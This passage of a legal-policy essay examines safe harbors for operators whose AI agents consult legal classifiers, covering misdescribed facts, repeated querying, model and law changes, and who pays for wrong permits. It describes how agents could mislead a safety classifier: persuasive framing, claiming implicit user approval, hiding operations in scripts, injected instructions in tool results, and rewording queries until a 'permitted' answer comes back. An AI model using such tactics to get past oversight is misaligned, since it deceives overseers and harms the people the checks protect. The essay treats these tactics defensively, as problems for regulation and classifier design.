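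The House of Lords had reached a similar result in *Regina v Inland Revenue Commissioners Ex Parte Matrix Securities Ltd* (1994). It held that the tax authority had properly withdrawn its approval of a complex tax scheme because the taxpayer had not disclosed everything. But not every gap in disclosure matters. Mitchell describes a 2016 landfill tax case in which the judge asked whether anything the companies said or left out had led to a ruling they would not otherwise have received. The judge found that nothing had, but the companies lost for other reasons.

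American courts are more forgiving when the police misdescribe facts. Police usually need a warrant to search a home, which a judge grants based on their sworn statement. In 1976 two Delaware detectives got a warrant to search the apartment of Jerome Franks, a suspect in a sexual assault. They swore that they had personally spoken to two people at the youth center where Franks worked, who had described his usual clothes. Franks's lawyer offered to prove that neither person had spoken to those detectives, but the state courts refused to hear the evidence.

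In *Franks v. Delaware* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court held that defendants can challenge a warrant if they make a substantial showing that an officer knowingly, or with reckless disregard for the truth, included a false statement in the warrant application. If the defendant proves this, the court disregards the false statement and decides whether the rest of the application justified the warrant. If it did not, prosecutors cannot use what the police found.

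According to Police1, a news site for police officers, every federal appeals court has extended *Franks* to omissions. A case note on the legal database Casemine explains that judges add the missing facts to the officer's statement, remove the false ones, and then test it again. NC Criminal Law's *Case Summaries* (2026) reports a case in which the court upheld the warrant because the missing information would have made no difference. *W.D.Tenn.: Def succeeds in a Franks challenge* describes a successful challenge. An investigator had left out that a man involved in a police-controlled operation made unmonitored stops at his grandmother's home, where he could have obtained the drugs. The court concluded that the investigator had intended to mislead the judge.

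| Rule | Facts that matter | Effect of an omission | Effect of an honest mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRS letter rulings | Controlling facts | Ends protection | Ends protection |
| FTC advice | All relevant facts | Ends protection | Probably ends protection |
| *MFK* | Facts that affected the ruling | Ends protection | Ends protection |
| *Franks* | Facts needed to justify the warrant | Defeats the warrant if knowing or reckless | None |

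The difference makes some sense, because taxpayers and companies describe their own affairs and can check them, while police officers often repeat what other people have told them. The retailer's agent describes the retailer's own plan, so the stricter approach seems the natural starting point. However, strictness reduces the benefit of honesty. If an honest operator still loses protection 5% of the time because of innocent mistakes, its average gain in the earlier example falls from 11 to 5.5, and d must rise to 8.9% to keep honesty worthwhile.

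*Franks* offers the better method for deciding whether a fact was material. A court has to guess what a human official would have answered, but if the provider has kept the classifier, an expert can run it on the corrected description. Because the answers may vary, the expert should run both descriptions many times. If the original description gets "permitted" in 19 of 20 runs and the corrected one in only 4, the missing fact was probably material. If the corrected description gets it in 18, the fact probably wasn't.

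A weakness of this method is that a poor classifier may ignore a fact that any lawyer would consider decisive. An operator that knew this could leave the fact out and later show that the omission made no difference. Deliberate deception should therefore end protection whatever the rerun shows, even though *Franks* would let a warrant survive a lie it did not depend on.

### Four failures in the retailer's case

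Suppose 300 of the 10,000 customers had replied "stop" to an earlier message. The classifier permits offers to past customers unless they have opted out. The court's later ruling on consent makes all 10,000 messages illegal, but the classifier could have caught those 300 if the agent had mentioned the replies.

The agent might falsely state, for example, that nobody on the list has opted out. If the agent knew this was false, the retailer should clearly lose protection. If it misread the records or made the claim up, as language models sometimes do, *Franks* might excuse the mistake. A safe harbor probably shouldn't, because the retailer is in the best position to check its own records. An operator that knows its agent sometimes invents facts but still lets it submit unchecked descriptions is arguably reckless anyway.

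The agent could instead omit the opt-outs and say only that the recipients are past customers. Each statement would be true, but the description as a whole would mislead, as the medical society's letter did. A provider can prevent much of this by asking specific questions. The IRS requires a completed checklist with each request, and a classifier could refuse to answer until the agent says how many recipients have opted out. The agent then has to disclose the number or lie, and a lie is easier to prove, which raises d. The retailer has a better excuse if the provider never asked about a fact and a careful operator would not have thought to mention it.

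An accurate description doesn't help if the agent then departs from it. The agent might promise to remove the 300 customers, receive a permit, and then send the offer to the old list. The classifier never permitted those messages, so they shouldn't be protected, whether the cause was dishonesty or a software bug. The IRS's "substantially as proposed" standard sensibly allows harmless changes, such as correcting a spelling mistake in the offer.

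Finally, a description may omit facts that the agent could not have known. Suppose the 300 customers had opted out through a public register that didn't publish their names until the day after the campaign. Taking away the retailer's protection would not make future descriptions more truthful, so the retailer should keep it, although it would lose it under a literal reading of the IRS's rules. The U.S. Supreme Court took a similar view in *Rugendorf v. United States* (1964), where an officer's statement repeated minor errors he had received second-hand.

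The retailer's knowledge has to count as well as the agent's. Otherwise a manager could delete the opt-out column from the customer list before giving it to the agent, which would then describe the plan honestly. Warrant law faces the same problem. According to a summary from NCJRS, a U.S. government library on criminal justice, a fellow officer's deliberate lie may fall within *Franks* even if someone else signed the statement. Courts also hold that failing to investigate fully is not reckless in itself, which may be fair to the police but is too lenient for a company that decides what its agent can see.

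The loss of protection can be partial. If the classifier would have permitted the other 9,700 messages given an accurate description, the retailer could lose protection for only the 300. At $500 a message, it would pay $150,000 instead of $5 million. If the campaign's $60,000 profit was spread evenly, those 300 messages earned about $1,800, so the smaller penalty is still a strong deterrent. But if the classifier would have blocked the whole campaign given an accurate description, the retailer should face the full penalty.

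### Showing the classifier the act itself

A provider can also avoid relying on the agent's description. In Claude Code's auto mode, the classifier reads the user's messages and the commands the agent proposes to run. Anthropic removes all of the agent's explanations because the agent could use them to talk the classifier into a bad decision, for instance by claiming that the user had implicitly approved the action earlier. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier evaluates the script's contents, which makes it harder to hide a dangerous operation behind a harmless-looking command.

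Anthropic also removes tool results, such as web pages and files, because they may contain hostile instructions. When Anthropic included both these results and the agent's messages, the classifier became worse at judging actions in which the agent had overreached. Anthropic thinks the longer record gave the agent's framing more influence. The classifier missed the fewest dangers when given only the commands, but it then blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

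The drawback of this design is that the classifier loses context. For example, if the agent tries to cancel a computing job using an identification number the user never mentioned, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked the number up or invented it.

If the retailer's provider used this approach, the classifier would receive the actual offer and list of recipients. The agent could no longer describe one campaign and send another, which would bring m′ closer to m. But whether the messages are legal depends on what the customers agreed to, and a list of phone numbers doesn't show that. The consent records are in the retailer's database, and auto mode would remove anything the agent had read there, so a legal classifier would need to look them up itself. Some laws also depend on why a person acts, which is one reason the IRS asks for the business reasons behind a transaction,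 but a command alone rarely shows a person's reasons.

Auto mode trusts the user because its purpose is to keep the agent within the user's wishes. But in a legal dispute, the operator is often the one with a reason to misrepresent the facts. If a manager falsely tells the agent that every customer has consented, a classifier that reads the message will have no evidence that it is false.

A similar problem arises when one agent delegates work to another. The first agent's instructions take the place of the user's messages, so the task looks fully authorized. Anthropic therefore runs the classifier when the first agent hands over the task, while the classifier can still see what the user asked for. A legal classifier would likewise have to check a claim about consent against the original record. It is probably best to show the classifier the act and the relevant records, require answers to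 specific questions, and leave out the agent's arguments.

### Records that tie the answer to the act

To prove a misdescription, a regulator needs evidence of what the agent submitted, how the classifier answered and what the agent then did. An honest operator needs the same evidence to defend itself. The medical society suggested that its accountants might have supplied any missing facts in a phone call with a tax official. But there was no evidence of what they discussed, and Sales refused to assume that the call had filled the gaps.

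A provider could give each query a number and store it with the description, the answer, the time and the version of the classifier. The agent would attach the same number to the act, here the instruction that sends the messages. Software can also calculate a hash of the plan, a short code that almost certainly changes if even one character does. If the hash of the offer and recipient list that the agent submitted matches the hash of what the messaging company sent, the agent did what it had described. A mismatch shows only that something changed, so a court would still have to decide whether the change mattered.

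A matching hash doesn't prove that the description was true. To show that nobody on the list had opted out, the retailer would also need a copy of its opt-out records from the time of the query. It might have to keep all these records for a long time, since the tax authority withdrew the medical society's ruling almost ten years after giving it.

No single party should keep the only log. An operator could lose or rewrite it, while a provider normally doesn't see the act and may want to lose an embarrassing "permitted" answer. The operator could keep the full record while the provider keeps the hash, the answer and the time. The operator then couldn't alter its description without detection, and the messaging company could supply independent evidence of what it sent. If the operator has to prove that its description was faithful, as English taxpayers do, it also has a strong reason to protect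 its records. A public provider might keep the full correspondence, as the FTC does for informal staff advice in its *Informal Advisory Opinion Request and Response Files*.

The IRS's perjury declaration is harder to copy, because no officer can personally check thousands of queries a day. An officer could instead certify every few months that the agent has access to all the records it needs and that staff have checked a sample of its descriptions. A separate penalty for a false certificate would be most useful where ordinary sanctions are too weak to stop operators from acting without a permit.

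These records create a privacy risk because a full record of the retailer's query would contain its marketing plans and 10,000 phone numbers. Leaving the full record with the retailer limits the exposure, but hashing each phone number separately would not hide it, since a computer can quickly try every possible ten-digit number. The software would have to add a secret random value before calculating each hash.

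Even private logs may discourage some operators from asking the classifier. Publishing its permits would let outsiders spot mistakes, but it would expose more than private logs do. The FTC normally puts requests for advice and its answers on the public record, including names, as soon as the applicant has the answer. The IRS also publishes its letter rulings, but first removes names and other identifying details, and taxpayers can ask it to delay publication until the transaction is complete. The IRS's approach would suit classifiers better because it doesn't reveal who asked.

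## Repeated queries, changed models and changed law

A safe harbor has to specify which answer counts and how long it remains valid. An accurate description is not enough if the agent submitted it ten times and the classifier answered "permitted" only once. A good answer can also go out of date when the provider changes its model or a court reinterprets the law.

### Asking until the answer is yes

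Suppose a classifier permits 11% of forbidden acts, and each query about the same act is an independent draw. An agent that queries n times about a forbidden act gets at least one "permitted" answer with probability 1 − 0.89ⁿ, which is 44% for five queries and 69% for ten.

In practice, a classifier's answers to repeated queries are correlated, because it usually gives the same answer to the same text. In Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's tests, Claude 3.5 gave the same answer every time on about nine in ten of the hard appeals cases, so repeating those queries would have added no information.

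The table compares three hypothetical classifiers that each permit 11% of forbidden acts on the first try. The first draws each answer independently. The second never changes its answer. The third always permits 8% of forbidden acts, always blocks 80%, and permits each of the remaining 12% a quarter of the time.

| Number of tries | Independent draws | Wavers on close cases | Never changes |
|---|---|---|---|
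| 1 | 11% | 11% | 11% |
| 5 | 44% | 17% | 11% |
| 10 | 69% | 19% | 11% |

Rewording the query moves a classifier back towards the first column, since models often change their verdict when the phrasing changes. According to Purushothama and colleagues, Choi had Claude 3.5 write the paraphrases for his study, and an agent could do the same with little effort. Providers can try to remove this weakness through training, which is the aim of *Information-Consistent Language Model Recommendations through Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2025).

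Switching classifiers also restores some variation. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme found that each model gave inconsistent answers on a mostly different set of cases. All three did so on only 24 of the 500 cases, though about 12 would be expected if their instability were unrelated. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while at least one model was right on 98.4%. So when the majority was wrong, at least one model was right about nine times in ten. That dissent could help an honest operator if it knew which model to believe, but an operator that only wants a "permitted" answer can use any model that gives one.

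*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models share more of their errors when they are more accurate or come from the same developer. An operator looking for a different answer would therefore have the best chance of getting one from weaker models by other developers. This is a reason to limit the safe harbor to answers from classifiers that meet a minimum standard.

Repeated asking also makes a permit weaker evidence that an act is lawful. When a tenth of queried acts are forbidden, a permit on the first try is wrong 1.2% of the time, as in the earlier table. If operators asked up to ten times and the draws were independent, the permits they got would be wrong 7.1% of the time. An act that drew one "forbidden" and one "permitted" would actually be forbidden 73% of the time, because this classifier so rarely blocks a lawful act. Correlation between answers would change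 that figure, but a "permitted" would probably still be much too weak to cancel an earlier "forbidden".

### How courts treat clients who shop for an opinion

Clients were shopping for favorable legal opinions long before they could query software. IP Glossary, an online reference on intellectual property, describes opinion shopping as informally asking several experts a question, perhaps varying the facts, and then commissioning a formal opinion from one who gave a favorable answer. An operator with its own copy of a classifier could likewise test descriptions in private and submit only one that the copy labeled "permitted", so the provider's log would contain a single query.

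Courts can respond by making the client produce the other opinions. The law firm McGuireWoods describes a 2006 patent case, *SEB v. Montgomery Ward*, in which the defendants relied on advice from two lawyers. The court also ordered them to hand over their communications with a third lawyer, even though they hired that lawyer after the lawsuit began. McGuireWoods cautions that patent cases raise unusual problems on this point, so other courts may demand less.

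A lawyer's approval also does little to protect a client who has good reason to distrust it. Bloomberg Government's *Advice of Counsel Safe Harbor Has Limits* describes businessmen whose lawyers had approved their business model. A federal appeals court still upheld their convictions, partly because of incriminating facts, such as their use of new shell companies to continue a scam. An earlier "forbidden" answer about the same act would be similarly incriminating for an operator.

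### Remedies for classifier shopping

An importer in the EU can ask a national customs authority for Binding Tariff Information (BTI), a decision on how to classify a product, which determines the duty on it. The decision binds both the importer and the authorities. Under the EU's customs code, *Regulation (EU) No 952/2013 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2013), authorities must refuse the application if the importer has already applied about the same goods at any customs office. The ban evidently hasn't ended attempts to get a more favorable decision from another authority, since the European Commission's *Release of revised guidelines for the Binding Tariff Information process* (2025) still lists preventing "BTI shopping" among the guidelines' purposes.

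A similar rule for classifiers would keep a forbidden act's chance of being permitted at 11%, however often the agent asked. But it would also make wrong blocks permanent. A classifier that blocks 0.4% of lawful acts would stop 3,600 out of 900,000, and the agents' operators would need a way to appeal to a person. Importers can appeal against a tariff decision, but human reviewers may be too slow for an agent facing a deadline, such as a sale that ends on Friday.

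American tax law instead requires a taxpayer requesting a letter ruling to tell the IRS about any earlier ruling or request on the same or a similar issue, including requests it withdrew. The taxpayer must also disclose related companies' rulings and requests, so a business can't avoid disclosure by asking through a subsidiary. If the IRS is about to rule against a taxpayer, it tells the taxpayer and offers a chance to withdraw the request. After a withdrawal, the IRS generally notifies the officials who examine the taxpayer's returns, and it may give them its views. It generally doesn't notify them if the taxpayer states in writing that it has abandoned the transaction.

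This approach would work well for classifiers. The record of a "forbidden" answer wouldn't hurt an operator that dropped its plan, but an operator that went ahead would have to explain why. The weakness is that the provider depends on the operator to be honest about its queries to other classifiers. Comparing hashes of the plans would catch few undisclosed queries, because an operator could change the hash by changing one word of the offer. An operator that lies about earlier answers should therefore lose its protection, as it would for any other material lie.

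The simplest remedy is to protect an operator only if no classifier had earlier answered "forbidden". That fits the 73% figure, but applied literally it would also deny protection to an operator that changed its plan in response to the answer. If the classifier blocks the text campaign because 300 customers have opted out, and the agent removes them, the new plan is a different act and should get a new answer. The IRS allows for such changes by telling taxpayers whether minor changes would produce a favorable ruling.

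If the classifier has already answered "forbidden", a later "permitted" for the same plan should not protect the agent unless the agent disclosed the earlier answer and a more careful reviewer, human or machine, then permitted the act. Operators could still correct wrong blocks this way, but they would gain nothing by repeating the query in the hope of a different answer.

### How official rulings end

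Even a permit from a single honest query can't last forever. The IRS, for example, may revoke a letter ruling that was wrong or no longer matches its views, either by letter or by publishing new guidance. A new statute or a U.S. Supreme Court decision can also end a ruling, but a proposed regulation has no effect. An examiner can't ignore a ruling that seems wrong, and the examiner's office has to refer the question to the office responsible for letter rulings.

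By default, the revocation of a ruling applies to every tax year still open to adjustment. But the IRS can limit it to the future, and generally does so for taxpayers who relied honestly on its mistake. In 2026 it revoked a June 2019 ruling on whether a change of accounting method could bring additional investment tax credits. It did not apply the revocation retroactively, because the taxpayer had relied on the ruling, according to Bloomberg Tax's *IRS Issues PLR Revoking Investment Tax Credit Ruling on Accounting Method Changes* (2026).

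When the IRS revokes a ruling that covers a series of acts, it ordinarily uses the date of each act to decide whether the ruling still applies. For example, if it had ruled that certain regular payments were tax-free, payments the taxpayer received after the ruling and before its revocation stay tax-free.

Section 259, the wage law defense, sets a similar cut-off by statute, so the employer doesn't depend on the agency's discretion. The text on GovInfo preserves the defense even if the agency later rescinds its ruling. The Code of Federal Regulations (2010) requires the ruling to be in effect when the employer relies on it. In the earlier example, the employer saved $80,000 a year by not paying 100 workers for security checks. If the employer still didn't pay for the checks after the agency withdrew its letter halfway through the year, it would keep $40,000 and owe the workers the other $40,000.

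### When the model changes

Suppose the provider installs a new model a month after the retailer's campaign, and the new model returns "forbidden" for the same description. The messages already sent should stay protected, because the retailer relied on the answer in force at the time, and a difference between the two models' answers doesn't establish which is right.

Messages the agent hasn't yet sent are a harder case. At each update, the provider would do better to cancel old permits only in the classes of acts where testing shows that the new model corrects a real error. Cancelling all of them would make agents ask again, which takes seconds, but each new query is another chance to block a lawful act. If the classifier wrongly blocks 0.4% of lawful acts and the answers are independent, a lawful act that needs 50 checks has an 18% chance of at least one wrong block. The remaining permits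 should have an expiry date. Tariff decisions generally last three years, according to the European Commission's *European Binding Tariff Information (EBTI)*, but a permit for a marketing campaign could reasonably expire in weeks.

An operator whose plan the old model blocked can also resubmit it after every update until a version permits it. This is fine if the new model is better, but the agent should have to disclose the old answer. Providers should also stop issuing protected answers from old versions, or operators will keep using whichever version was most lenient.

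### When the law changes

If a court holds that a past purchase isn't consent, messages the retailer sent before the decision should keep their protection, but later ones should not. Section 259 produces this result. The result under the IRS's approach is less certain, because that approach protects past reliance only if the law hasn't changed, and courts usually treat their decisions as stating what a statute meant all along.

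Which court ruled also matters. The IRS procedure names only one court whose decisions can end a ruling, the U.S. Supreme Court. In the EU, a judgment of the Court of Justice can lead customs authorities to revoke a tariff decision. Hundreds of trial judges would issue rulings relevant to a classifier that covers the whole United States, and some of those rulings would contradict each other. If each ruling ended protection automatically, a single judge's mistake could halt lawful campaigns nationwide.

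The provider could instead review new decisions and announce which "permitted" answers it is withdrawing. An operator would be protected until the announcement, unless its agent already knew of a contrary binding decision. Under *Section 210.79*, as reproduced by LegalFix, the U.S. International Trade Commission gives people notice and a chance to respond before it revokes its advice. A provider withdrawing thousands of answers at once couldn't hear from everyone first, but it could notify every affected agent within seconds.

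### An agent halfway through a task

Suppose the agent is sending 1,000 messages a day for ten days, and the provider withdraws the permit at the end of the fourth day. The first 4,000 messages are protected. If the agent sends the other 6,000, the retailer faces a penalty of $500 a message, or $3 million. Agents on long tasks should therefore check for withdrawals before each batch, and an operator that switches off this check shouldn't be able to claim as a defense that its agent didn't receive notice of the withdrawal.

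A classifier's permission may be withdrawn partway through a task that can't easily be divided. For example, an agent might order 500 lamps from abroad after a classifier permits their labels, and the provider might withdraw that permission while the lamps are at sea. Under EU customs law, revoking a favorable decision generally doesn't affect goods that have already entered a customs procedure under it, and the authorities can delay a revocation for up to a year in exceptional cases. A safe harbor could similarly cover steps the agent can't undo, but not the next order. The case for extra time is much weaker if finishing the task would injure someone, for instance because the lamps turn out to be a fire risk.

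### What the record must fix

These rules depend on knowing exactly which answer the agent had and when. A taxpayer with a letter ruling on a completed transaction must attach it to the relevant tax return, or give its date and control number if filing electronically. A classifier's record needs more detail because the classifier can change.

The record should give the exact version of the model, along with its instructions and settings. "GPT-4o" isn't precise enough, which is why Blair-Stanek and Van Durme specify the release of November 20, 2024. Even with these details, an expert may not be able to reproduce the answer later. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme suggest that a model's answers may vary even when its settings are fixed, because different servers round numbers slightly differently or add them in a different order. The company may also have retired the model by the time of a trial.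 The provider should therefore store the original answer and, where it can, keep a working copy of the classifier.

The record should include the times of the answer and of each act, to show whether the agent acted before or after a withdrawal. It should also list the statutes, regulations and court decisions the classifier used, and the date its collection of law was last updated. If the decision on past purchases came out the day after the query, nobody made a mistake. If it had been public for six months and the classifier never retrieved it, the provider has an error to correct, and a court may ask why the retailer's agent didn't find it either.

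### Whether one operator's permit protects another

Suppose a second retailer plans an identical campaign and learns that the first received a "permitted" answer. Most American rules on official rulings wouldn't let it rely on that answer. A taxpayer may not rely on another taxpayer's letter ruling, even in the same industry, and an accountant can't extend one client's protection to another. As a narrow exception, shareholders may use a ruling issued to their company to work out their own directly related tax. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Affected parties* (2006) likewise allows only those who requested an opinion from the federal health department's inspector general to use it.

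One reason to limit a ruling to the person who requested it is that the agency examined only that person's facts. A second retailer may think its campaign is identical to the requester's when its customers signed a different form. The limit also reduces the damage if the ruling is wrong. And someone who never knew of a ruling didn't rely on it. FindLaw's *In reliance on* (2025) reproduces a wage regulation under which an employer has no defense if it learned of a helpful interpretation only after breaking the law.

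American election law takes the opposite approach. A statute reproduced on CustomsMobile lets anyone rely on a Federal Election Commission advisory opinion if their activity is "indistinguishable in all its material aspects" from the activity it describes. The eCFR contains nearly the same rule for formal opinions on government ethics. These rules treat like cases alike and spare people from paying for advice the agency has already given. Without such a rule, it would be hard to justify charging the second retailer $5 million for messages that cost the first one nothing.

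For classifiers, the personal rule seems the better default. The second retailer's agent can query the classifier itself in seconds, which puts its own facts on the record. Transferable permits would also bring back the problem of repeated queries. If 20 retailers each submit the same forbidden plan once, and the answers are independent, there is a 90% chance that at least one gets a permit. All 20 could then use it, even though none had asked twice.

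A provider could still publish selected answers after a human review and let anyone with materially identical facts rely on them. It should publish the "forbidden" answers too, so that operators can't share the one favorable result and ignore the other 19. Within a single company, an answer given to one agent should apply to the others. If one of the retailer's agents gets a "permitted" answer, the others can rely on it for the same campaign. The retailer also can't disregard a "forbidden" answer and send another agent to ask again.

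## Who pays when the classifier wrongly permits harm

Even a safe harbor that carefully defines which answers count will protect some acts that harm people. The protection only changes who bears the loss. If the retailer doesn't have to compensate its customers for the illegal messages, the customers bear the loss unless the provider, an insurer or the taxpayer pays.

### One year of wrong permits

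Suppose agents send a classifier a million queries in a year, and 1% of the proposed acts are forbidden. As in the earlier examples, the classifier permits 11% of forbidden acts and blocks 0.4% of lawful ones. Each forbidden act that goes ahead causes an average of $5,000 in harm to others (h), and each act is worth $100 to its operator (b).

| | Forbidden acts | Lawful acts |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | 10,000 | 990,000 |
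| Permitted | 1,100 | 986,040 |
| Blocked | 8,900 | 3,960 |

The 1,100 wrong permits lead to $5.5 million of harm, or about $5.57 for each of the 987,140 "permitted" answers. The 3,960 wrong blocks cost operators another $396,000 in lost gains. Any penalties would be added to these amounts.

The classifier still prevents most of the harm, which would have been $50 million if agents had carried out all 10,000 forbidden acts. But that does not compensate someone who loses $5,000 through one of the remaining 1,100. A charge of $5.57 on each permit would cover every victim's loss, so the operators could easily bear the losses if they all shared them.

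It also matters who could have prevented the mistake. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that accident law should look for the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that could have avoided the accident at the lowest cost. That party may not have enough money to compensate the victims, so a rule has to give it a reason to prevent errors and also ensure that someone can pay.

### If the victims bear the loss

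If the operator and the provider are both fully immune, the victims bear the whole $5.5 million loss. They can't prevent the mistakes, and many can't afford to lose $5,000. Some have insurance for injuries or damaged property, but they pay the premiums themselves, so this insurance gives operators and providers no reason to be careful.

Full immunity also encourages acts that do more harm than good. If an act the classifier permitted has a 5% chance of actually being forbidden, the expected harm is $250, but an immune operator will still go ahead for a gain of $100.

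### If the operator bears the loss

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) bars defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly caused harm from arguing that the AI caused it autonomously. The rule took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts. Under it, the retailer couldn't avoid paying by arguing that its agent acted autonomously, and the provider couldn't make that argument about its classifier.

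The statute still allows other defenses, and defendants can present evidence about causation, what they could have foreseen, and other people's share of the fault. The retailer could argue that the "permitted" answer made the violation hard to foresee, or that the provider was partly to blame. If California enacted a safe harbor, it would probably count as another defense the statute allows.

In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) points out that the California law doesn't settle how to divide responsibility between an AI system's user and its developer. Yao proposes that courts use the record of the interaction to find where events departed from what the user had authorized. In the retailer's case, a court would see from that record that the mistake came from the classifier's reading of the law, not from the agent's description.

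In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the best-known ruling against blaming the software, a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay about 650 Canadian dollars in damages for negligent misrepresentation. The airline's chatbot had told Jake Moffatt that passengers could claim a bereavement discount after they had traveled, but the airline's policy did not allow this. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements, and the tribunal rejected the argument (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, *Law at the Speed of AI*, 2026).

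*Moffatt* differs somewhat from the retailer's case, because Air Canada ran the chatbot and Moffatt relied on it. The decision supports the customers' argument that the retailer can't avoid liability by blaming its agent. But it also gives the retailer an argument, since the retailer relied on the provider's classifier much as Moffatt relied on the airline's chatbot. The tribunal's decisions do not bind other courts.

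Operators can cheaply prevent some errors, such as those caused by out-of-date customer records. They can do much less about a classifier's legal errors, because a lawyer's review is worth its cost only when a lot is at stake. Operators can usually pay for modest harm, and it seems fair that they should, since they keep the gain from the act, but one serious mistake could bankrupt a small operator.

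The agent can't pay unless someone gives it assets. A law could require operators to deposit $20,000 for each agent, which would cover four average claims. The money would still come from the operator, but the deposit would help victims who can't find out who sent the agent. Hadfield proposes a public registry of agents, as do Blycha and colleagues. A registry would make operators easier to find but wouldn't guarantee that they could pay.

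### What the provider owes under contract and negligence law

A retailer that has compensated its customers may want the provider to reimburse it, but the contract is usually the first obstacle. Software companies often disclaim any promise that their output is correct and cap their liability at what the buyer paid over the past year. If the retailer bought 2,000 answers at $6 each in that year, such a cap would limit its claim to $12,000, although it paid its customers $100,000.

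Without such terms, the retailer might sue for negligent misstatement. In *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1964), an advertising agency lost more than £17,000 after relying on a bank's favorable reference for a client that then failed. The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, accepted that someone who gives such information can owe a duty of care to the person who relies on it. But the agency lost the case because the bank had stated that it gave the reference "without responsibility".

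American law has a similar rule for businesses that carelessly supply false information to guide other people's transactions. It mainly protects the people they meant to guide, so it would help the retailer more than its customers, who did not rely on the information. The retailer would also have to prove carelessness, which would be difficult if the provider had tested the classifier well and published its 11% miss rate, because the retailer should then have expected an occasional wrong permit.

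Victims may have another claim, against the classifier's provider, if the classifier in effect makes the operator's decisions. Blycha and colleagues cite *Mobley v. Workday*, in which a federal court in California let a claim proceed that a company selling AI screening software had acted as the employer's agent. The retailer's customers could make a similar argument, but a company that only answers questions has less control over the outcome than one that screens out job applicants.

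### European product liability

European law is about to make more software providers liable even if they weren't careless. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) covers products that companies first supply after December 9, 2026. Germany's draft implementing law is due to take effect on the same date, according to McDermott's *Key changes in the revised German Product Liability Act*. The directive treats software as a product, including AI systems used over the internet. Someone injured by a defective product can claim compensation from the manufacturer without proving fault, and no contract can exclude the claim.

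The directive would not help the retailer's customers. It covers only death, personal injury, damage to property, and the loss of data that people don't use for work. Its preamble rules out liability for purely economic loss or an invasion of privacy alone, and an unwanted text message causes at most one of these. The retailer couldn't claim under the directive either, because only human beings can.

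The earlier example of imported lamps is a better test. Suppose the classifier permits labels that lack a required heat warning, and a lamp starts a fire that injures a buyer. The directive covers that kind of harm, but the buyer would still have to show that the classifier was a defective product.

This is uncertain because the preamble also excludes information, such as the content of an e-book. The EU's Court of Justice made a similar distinction under the previous directive in *Krone* (2021). A newspaper had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes, and a reader was hurt. Mantrov's *Newspaper Advice That Causes Damage Is Not Covered by the Product Liability* explains that the Court held that harmful content does not make a newspaper a defective product. A classifier's bare "permitted" looks quite similar to the newspaper's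 advice.

The opposing argument is that the provider supplies working software whose output can directly determine whether an agent acts. The European Law Institute's *Liability for Defective Software Under the New EU Product Liability Regime* (2026) suggests asking whether a company offers software as a tool for its users or uses software to deliver a service. A classifier that agents can query at any time could be a tool, but a provider might describe it as an automated advice service. The Institute presents its test as tentative until the Court of Justice rules. It also thinks a company could be liable as the manufacturer of software it developed for its own service, even if the directive doesn't cover the service itself.

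Some of the directive's other rules would favor the injured buyer. When a product's purpose is to prevent damage, courts must consider whether it failed to do so, a rule that fits a classifier that checks safety labels. A mistake by the operator wouldn't reduce what the provider owed the victim. If the agent's developer had built the classifier into the agent, the classifier might count as a component, and the developer could be liable too. The Institute warns that causation may be hard to prove when an AI's output only prompted a person to make a harmful decision. It should be easier to prove when an agent acts on the answer automatically.

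### The Munich ruling on Google's AI answers

A German court has treated an AI-generated answer as the provider's own statement. In LG München I (2026), a publishing house and its subsidiary sued Google over AI Overviews, the summaries shown with its search results. When someone searched for the publisher's name and the German word for "scam", the summary said that the publisher was known for dubious practices and connected it with unrelated companies. None of the web pages cited in the summary made that connection.

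German courts had generally held search engines responsible for other people's content only after someone notified them of an obvious violation. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* (2026) describes why a Munich court refused to apply that rule to Google's AI Overviews. The summaries used their own wording and structure, they contained claims that appeared in none of the sources, and the publishers would otherwise have had nobody to sue over those claims. The court ordered Google not to repeat most of the statements, with fines of up to 250,000 euros for each violation.

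Google argued that users know they should check AI-generated answers. The court replied that users' ability to check a false statement doesn't excuse the company that made it, and that the AI summaries would be much less useful if people had to verify every one. The same objection applies to a provider that sells "permitted" answers and tells operators not to rely on them.

However, the ruling doesn't establish that providers must compensate people who relied on a wrong answer. The publishers won an interim injunction, which doesn't require fault under German law, while a damages claim generally does. The false statements were also about the publishers, whereas a "permitted" answer contains no statement about the retailer's customers.

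Google has said it will appeal (Security Management, 2026). In *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, Vetrugno (2026) sees the decision as part of a wider trend and cites similar rulings from Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm. The Hamm case may go to Germany's Federal Court of Justice. According to PPC Land, the Frankfurt court accepted that Google could be liable in principle but dismissed the claim because the summary was not false.

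### When the provider is the government

An operator that relied on a U.S. federal agency's classifier will find it even harder to recover its loss. The Federal Tort Claims Act lets people sue the government for many kinds of employee negligence but excludes claims that arise out of misrepresentation. In *United States v. Neustadt* (1961), the Supreme Court applied this exclusion to home buyers who overpaid because of a careless government appraisal. A retailer that owed compensation because it trusted an agency's "permitted" answer would very likely lose for the same reason.

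The customers might argue that they are suing over careless operation of the classifier, not over a statement made to them. In *Block v. Neal* (1983), the Supreme Court allowed a claim that officials had negligently supervised the building of a house, because the duty to supervise carefully was separate from any duty to give accurate information. But the argument is weaker here because a classifier does little except give answers. The Act also excludes claims over policy choices, which might include how lenient to make the classifier.

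The Act doesn't cover negligence by contractors. If a certified contractor ran the classifier, the victims would have to sue the contractor, which may have much less money than the government.

An agency that runs its own classifier can improve it, and the government can afford to pay victims, so the exclusion is hard to justify by either test. Congress could exempt official classifiers from the exclusion, perhaps with a limit on the total payout for each wrong answer.

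### Why provider liability alone leads to over-blocking

If the provider must pay for all the harm, it will block too many lawful acts, because it receives only a small part of their benefit. The argument for making it pay for everything is that it designs and tests the classifier.

Let r again be the chance that a permitted act is forbidden. If the operator's gain counts only when the act is lawful, society benefits on average from permitting an act when (1 − r)b is greater than rh, which rearranges to

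r < b/(b + h)

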